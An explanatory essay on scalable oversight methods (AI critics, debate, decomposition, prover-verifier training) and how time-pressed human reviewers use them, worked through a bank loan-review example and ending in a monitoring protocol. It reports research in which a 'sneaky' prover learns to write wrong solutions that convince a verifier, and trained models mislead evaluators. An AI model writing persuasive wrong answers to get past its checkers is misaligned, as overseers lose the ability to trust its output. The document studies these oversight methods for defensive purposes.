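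Reviewers who started from CriticGPT's comments wrote more thorough reviews than reviewers working alone, and reported fewer imaginary bugs than CriticGPT did. But their reviews were no more thorough than CriticGPT's own. They kept or deleted its comments more often than they added new ones. This suggests that people are better at removing a critic's false alarms than at finding what it missed, even when they have 50 minutes.

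McAleese and colleagues also ran the critic on answers from ChatGPT's training data that a first rater had called flawless. When it reported a problem, a second rater agreed in 24% of cases that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. Without critiques, second raters substantially lowered the rating of only 6% of "flawless" answers. The critic was therefore good at finding answers to recheck, but about three in four of its reports didn't lead to a much lower rating. Reviewers can sort through these reports if they have 50 minutes, but may learn to ignore them if they have only 20 seconds.

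A shared critique may also make reviewers' opinions more alike. In a small trial in *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026), four people rated a research paper using the same AI-written critique and gave it 5, 5, 5 and 6. The original conference reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. A trial on one paper can't establish a general effect, and the original scores weren't necessarily better. But people who work from the same list of issues will probably miss whatever it leaves out.

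The critic's effect also depends on how much of its output people see. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) had people check the accuracy of sentences written by Google's Gemini, at roughly four minutes per sentence, and showed different groups different parts of an AI fact-checker's output. On the 280 sentences where the fact-checker was least confident, people working alone were right 69.3% of the time. Search results and quoted evidence raised this to 73.3%. When people also saw the fact-checker's reasoning and verdict, they did worse than unaided people on the sentences it had got wrong.

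When Jain and colleagues repeated the test after the pool of raters had gained more practice, the evidence no longer helped, and the full display with verdict and confidence lowered accuracy. A bank that tests its critic on new reviewers should test it again some months later.

### Debate

Irving and colleagues proposed debate in 2018. In a common version, two copies of the same model argue in rounds:

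1. Each debater writes an opening argument without seeing the other's.
2. In later rounds, each reads the earlier arguments and tries to rebut them.
3. A judge reads the transcript and picks an answer.

Debate should help most with criteria that require judgement, such as affordability. If an applicant has a second loan, the reviewer doesn't have to find it herself, because the model arguing against approval has a reason to mention it. The method assumes that refuting a lie is easier than telling a convincing one.

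*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known evidence for debate with human judges. Judges answered questions about science-fiction stories they couldn't read, while the debaters had the full text. Human judges were right 88% of the time with debate, 78% with consultancy and 60% without any help. In consultancy, a single model argues for an answer that may be right or wrong, and the judge asks it questions. With AI judges, more persuasive debaters led to more accurate decisions, while more persuasive consultants led to less accurate ones.

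A tool marked each quotation that appeared in the story, and judges were told to trust only those. A hurried judge could easily rely on the marks, but a mark proves only that the words are in the source, not that they answer the question. One side could quote a genuine bank statement that shows a regular salary, even though another statement shows the second loan. If the reviewer counts marked quotations, or picks the side that sounds more confident, the debate has replaced the affordability check with an easier one. None of the experiments tested whether judges do this when they are short of time.

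Debates also take a long time to read. Khan and colleagues limited each transcript to 900 words, which takes 225 seconds to read at four words a second. The loan reviewer could read 128 such debates in a shift if she did nothing else. In 96 seconds, she would probably read the openings but miss most of the rebuttals, which are supposed to expose lies.

Two experiments suggest that opening arguments alone don't help much. Jain and colleagues found that people did no better than they did alone when one of the displays showed them the case for both verdicts without rebuttals. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, gave each of 192 people four questions on law, medicine or the grammar of an invented language. Everyone could question an AI model, and half first read its arguments for both answers. The arguments didn't improve accuracy overall, but they did help on questions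 where the model was wrong.

People in that experiment spent about seven minutes per question and were right 71% of the time. The model alone was right 75% of the time, so they would have scored higher by always accepting its answer, but they would have caught none of its errors. Each person got one question that the model had answered wrongly, and they corrected 72 of those 192 errors, a catch rate of 37.5%. In 20 of the 72 cases, the model had switched to the right answer during the conversation. Recchia and colleagues attribute only 40 of the 72 corrections to people drawing out contradictions or piecing together what the model told them.

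*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest recent test of debate with human judges. Across five experiments, 507 people chose between two statements about an unfamiliar scientific or technological topic, such as mirror life. About half began with a mistaken belief about the topic. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 then debated in three short turns each. Judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after debate, while consultancy produced no improvement.

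That is a real gain, but judges still chose the wrong answer 42% of the time. They were right more often when they were confident. Carro and colleagues found that 75% of judgements were right when confidence was at least 85 out of 100, but only 28% of judgements met that threshold. Combining several people's votes and giving confident ones more weight raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. A bank could use such a panel for a few difficult loans but not for 300 a day.

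Letting another AI model judge the debates would be cheaper. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) tested this on tasks that included mathematics, coding and logic, and debate beat consultancy on all of them. But as Carro and colleagues point out, when the judge had the same information as the debaters, debate didn't consistently beat having the judge answer the question directly. In Carro and colleagues' own tests, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4% but lowered that of Gemma-3-4B, a much smaller model, from 72.3% to 47.5%.

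The loan reviewer's situation is somewhere between these settings. She has the whole file, so she could find out anything the debaters know. But she can't read most of it in 96 seconds, which makes her more like the judges who weren't allowed to see the story.

### Decomposition

To decompose criterion D, affordability, the reviewer or a model would:

1. List what the decision depends on, such as income, living costs, existing debts and the new repayment.
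2. Answer each part separately, with a reference to the document that supports it.
3. Combine the answers according to a fixed rule, for example that repayments can't exceed 35% of income.

When a review is broken into parts, each part may take seconds to check, and a mistake is easy to trace. But every part can look fine even though the whole is wrong. A reviewer might confirm the salary, the living costs and the one listed loan without asking whether the list of debts is complete. Similarly, complex bugs in code can be spread over many lines, and McAleese and colleagues didn't test their critic on bugs of that kind.

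Decomposition can also increase false alarms. Suppose a criterion has ten parts, reviewers wrongly fail 2% of good files on each part, and a single failure is enough for rejection. If these errors are independent, 1 − 0.98<sup>10</sup>, or about 18%, of good files will be rejected. A manager might respond by telling reviewers to ignore single failures, which would also let real errors through.

A Stanford trial resembles the five-criterion example. For *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) worked with the Superior Court of Los Angeles County on debt cases in which the debtor never responded. Before ruling for the creditor, the court has to check more than a dozen legal requirements in a file of about 55 pages, and staff have about four minutes per case. Research assistants who applied the project's guidelines in full needed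 14.1 minutes, so the court's coverage ratio is roughly 0.28.

The court's record suggests that the review had little effect. In a random sample of 92 requests, the court had rejected none for failing the audited requirements, although six had defects that should have blocked the judgment. The audit doesn't show which checks staff had skipped, so it's unclear whether they had reduced the review to one easy check or were rubber-stamping the requests.

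For the trial, the researchers split seven requirements into smaller questions. An AI assistant answered each question and linked its answer to a passage in the file. Sixty-six law students reviewed 12 cases each, half of them with the assistant. The assistant raised their average accuracy by 5.3 percentage points and cut review time by 26%. By these figures, a case took about 5.8 minutes without the assistant and 4.3 with it, close to the time the court has available.

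Worledge and colleagues also report catch rates for each requirement. Two of the seven had no defects in the sample, so the table shows the other five.

| Requirement | Reviews of defective cases | Caught without AI | Caught with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last payment is proven and recent enough | 32 | 91% | 97% |
| Debtor's address is proven | 19 | 68% | 63% |
| Amount requested matches the original claim | 18 | 61% | 94% |
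| Balance is proven | 14 | 79% | 86% |
| Every past owner of the debt is documented | 6 | 50% | 50% |

Across all rows, the catch rate rose from 75% to 84%. Most of that rise came from one requirement, comparing two amounts, where students with the assistant caught 17 of 18 defects instead of 11. The other changes were one or two reviews each. The catch rate did not improve for the chain of ownership, which requires more reasoning, but six reviews are too few to draw a conclusion. Much of the gain in accuracy came from fewer wrongful rejections.

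Students had up to ten minutes per case, and any question still unanswered by then counted as satisfied. Running out of time therefore favoured the creditor, as it favours the applicant in patent examination. Worledge and colleagues expect that a shorter limit might hurt unaided reviewers more than aided ones. That is plausible, but a shorter limit could also lead aided reviewers to stop opening the linked passages and accept every answer marked "satisfied". The researchers plan a year-long study at the court, which could show whether this happens.

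### Prover-verifier training

Critique, debate and decomposition all add something for the reviewer to read. Prover-verifier training tries to make the original answer easier to check. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, tested it on grade-school maths problems with known answers:

1. They trained a small model, the verifier, to predict whether a solution was correct.
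2. They trained a larger model, the prover, to play two roles. In the helpful role it earned rewards for solutions that were correct and convinced the verifier, and in the sneaky role for solutions that were wrong but convinced it.
3. They retrained the verifier on both kinds of solution and repeated the process.

Ideally the verifier would accept every correct solution from the helpful prover and reject every wrong one. In practice, training made the verifier harder to fool, and people who checked solutions under a time limit became more accurate on the helpful prover's solutions. The helpful prover solved fewer problems than a model trained only to be correct, a gap the researchers call a "legibility tax".

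The method might make an affordability calculation quick for the loan reviewer to follow, but she could then fall back on clarity when judging it. A tidy calculation that leaves out the second loan is as easy to follow as one that includes it. As training went on, people became worse at judging the sneaky solutions, so a wrong answer can be written to read well. Wen and colleagues' trained models misled evaluators without being instructed to.

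The training also needs problems with known answers, which a bank has for arithmetic but not, until much later, for affordability.

### How much time the judges had

None of these experiments compared the same method under light and heavy loads.

| Study | Method | Time or reading limit |
|---|---|---|
| Saunders and colleagues | Critique | No time limit |
| McAleese and colleagues | Critique | Median of about 50 minutes per item |
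| Jain and colleagues | Evidence, verdicts and one-round debate | About 4 minutes per item |
| Khan and colleagues | Debate | Transcripts of up to 900 words |
| Recchia and colleagues | Questioning a model, with or without opposing arguments | About 7 minutes per question |
| Carro and colleagues | Debate | Debates of up to about 600 words |
| Worledge and colleagues | Decomposition with AI answers | Up to 10 minutes per case |
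| Kirchner and colleagues | Prover-verifier training | One time-limited setting |

Kenton and colleagues used only AI judges, so their results don't measure human time. Several of the other studies gave people minutes for a single item, while the loan reviewer has 96 seconds for five criteria. The claim that a flag or a quotation becomes the only check reviewers still make under time pressure is therefore still a prediction.

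*Looks Fine to Me* (2026), an interview study, offers indirect support. People who used AI under time pressure said they put finishing the task ahead of understanding how the AI had produced its output. Some also described continuing to interact with the AI without thinking about the content. A reviewer who opens every critique may likewise not be thinking about what the critiques say.

Researchers could test this prediction by giving reviewers the same files and critic but varying the time per file, for example four minutes, 96 seconds and 20 seconds. They would plant errors under each criterion, including some that the critic misses. If reviewers keep confirming the critic's flags but catch fewer unflagged errors as the time gets shorter, their review has shrunk to checking the flags.

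### Why several critics can miss the same error

The benefit of adding critics depends on whether they miss the same errors. Suppose one critic finds 60% of errors. If three such critics' misses were unrelated, together they would find 1 − 0.4<sup>3</sup>, or 94%, and the reviewer's overall catch rate would rise from 70% to 95%. If they all missed the same errors, the overall rate would stay at 70%.

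Scientific peer review provides some evidence that AI critics overlap more than human critics do. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026), 45 scientists spent 469 hours judging 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers, most of them from *Nature Communications*. The criticisms came from the journals' human reviewers and from GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro. When the researchers paired each criticism from one AI reviewer with each from another, 21.0% of the pairs made the same point about the same part of the paper, compared with 3.1% for two human reviewers.

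The sevenfold difference is partly due to review length. The AI reviewers could list at most five criticisms and averaged about four, while people averaged about nine. If two reviewers share half of their points, 12.5% of the possible pairs of points match when each lists four, but only 5.6% match when each lists nine. Review length therefore accounts for a little more than a factor of two, which leaves a large difference unexplained.

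The AI reviewers often made good criticisms. The scientists rated 60% of GPT-5.2's criticisms as correct, significant and well supported, compared with 48% of those from each paper's best human reviewer. About a quarter of the AI reviewers' points were ones no human had raised.

Counting how many of the best human criticisms AI reviewers also raise is a better way to tell whether they miss the same things than measuring their agreement, since reviewers can agree on what to criticise and still miss different things. One AI reviewer raised 36.3% of the best human criticisms, and all three together raised 59.2%. If their misses were unrelated, the three would have raised about 74%. Some of the shortfall may come from points that are hard for any reviewer to notice, but the three models come from different companies and still missed about 41% of these criticisms.

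They therefore achieved about 60% of the gain that unrelated misses would have produced. If the bank's critics did the same, three of them would find about 80% of the errors under C, D and E, and the reviewer's overall catch rate would be 85% instead of 95%. False alarms would increase too. If each critic independently flags 10% of sound files, 27% of those files will get at least one flag.

Kim and colleagues also found that the AI reviewers shared weaknesses. They often treated normal practice in a field as a fault, and they reported information as missing when it was elsewhere in the paper. In a bank, an AI critic that loses track of long files might report that a payslip is missing when it is on page 40. The human reviewer would have to search for it, so a flag that should take ten seconds to check would take minutes.

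Letting critics discuss a file before the reviewer sees it could make matters worse. When Carro and colleagues had three copies of one model discuss a debate, a judge that alone held the right answer abandoned it 25.8% of the time, while a judge that alone held the wrong answer switched to the right one only 17.7% of the time. With seven judges from different models, the pattern reversed: lone judges abandoned the right answer 11.1% of the time and switched to it 27.8% of the time. A bank that uses several critics should choose different models and show the reviewer each one's flags separately, so that discussion can't remove a correct minority view.

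### A protocol for the loan queue

The following protocol is for the bank's 300 files a day, one critic per file and the 60% detection rate from the example. The numbers would be different elsewhere.

Each reviewer's workload needs a limit, because rejections take time beyond the 95 seconds for the five checks. If writing up a rejection takes ten minutes and the reviewer rejects 7% of files, the average file takes 137 seconds. One reviewer can then handle 210 files a shift, so the bank needs two reviewers. Files above the limit wait, and the system must not approve them automatically.

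Each day the manager adds 15 files with seeded errors, three for each of the five criteria. The manager also records whether the critic flagged each file, because the catch rate alone doesn't show why an error was missed. If the reviewer approved a flagged file, the problem is probably fatigue, lack of time or distrust of the flags. If the critic didn't flag the file, the critic has a blind spot.

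**Rotating the critics** means sending each file at random to one of three critics from different developers. If one critic can't recognise a certain kind of forged payslip and the other two can, two-thirds of those forgeries get flagged, whereas none would if that critic reviewed every file. Rotation doesn't raise the average catch rate, because each file still gets only one critic, but it also lets the manager compare the critics on the same criteria.

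**The reviewers should check some unflagged files without the critic.** They spend about 13.7 of their combined 16 hours on the real and seeded files. In the remaining time, they can apply C, D and E in full to about 15 random files that the critic didn't flag. At the assumed detection rate, they would find roughly one missed error every two days, including kinds of error that nobody thought to seed.

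**The bank stops approvals when a criterion fails.** After about seven working days, each criterion has had 20 seeds. For C, D and E, reviewers should catch about 12 of the 20, and the bank stops approvals if they catch seven or fewer. If the true catch rate for a criterion is still 60%, the chance of a stop is about 2%. If the rate has halved to 30%, the chance is 77%. For A and B, where reviewers should catch nearly everything, three misses are enough to stop approvals.

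Seven days is a long time to wait if a criterion has collapsed completely, so the bank also stops if reviewers miss the first five seeds for any criterion. With a 60% catch rate, the chance of missing all five is 1%.

Evidence for these parts is uneven, and nobody has tested the combination.

| Part | Status |
|---|---|
| AI answers with linked evidence for each criterion | Tested by Worledge and colleagues on law students, with up to ten minutes per case |
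| Evidence without the critic's verdict | Tested by Jain and colleagues; it helped at first but not after raters had more practice |
| Seeded errors | In use at airports and in a forensic laboratory; using them to test a reviewer and a critic together is a proposal |
| Load limit | Proposal |
| Rotating critics | Proposal, with indirect support from mixed panels of AI judges |
| Full review of random unflagged files | Proposal; the same laboratory runs similar blind checks without AI critics |
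| Stopping rule | Proposal |

Stopping approvals would add more than 200 files to the backlog each day, because two reviewers can fully review only 96 a day without the critic. The seed records help the manager decide what to fix. If the critic is at fault, the bank can switch to another one and test it on new seeds. If reviewers are approving flagged files, the bank needs to reduce their load or find out why they no longer trust the flags. Someone who isn't responsible for clearing the backlog should decide when approvals can start again.
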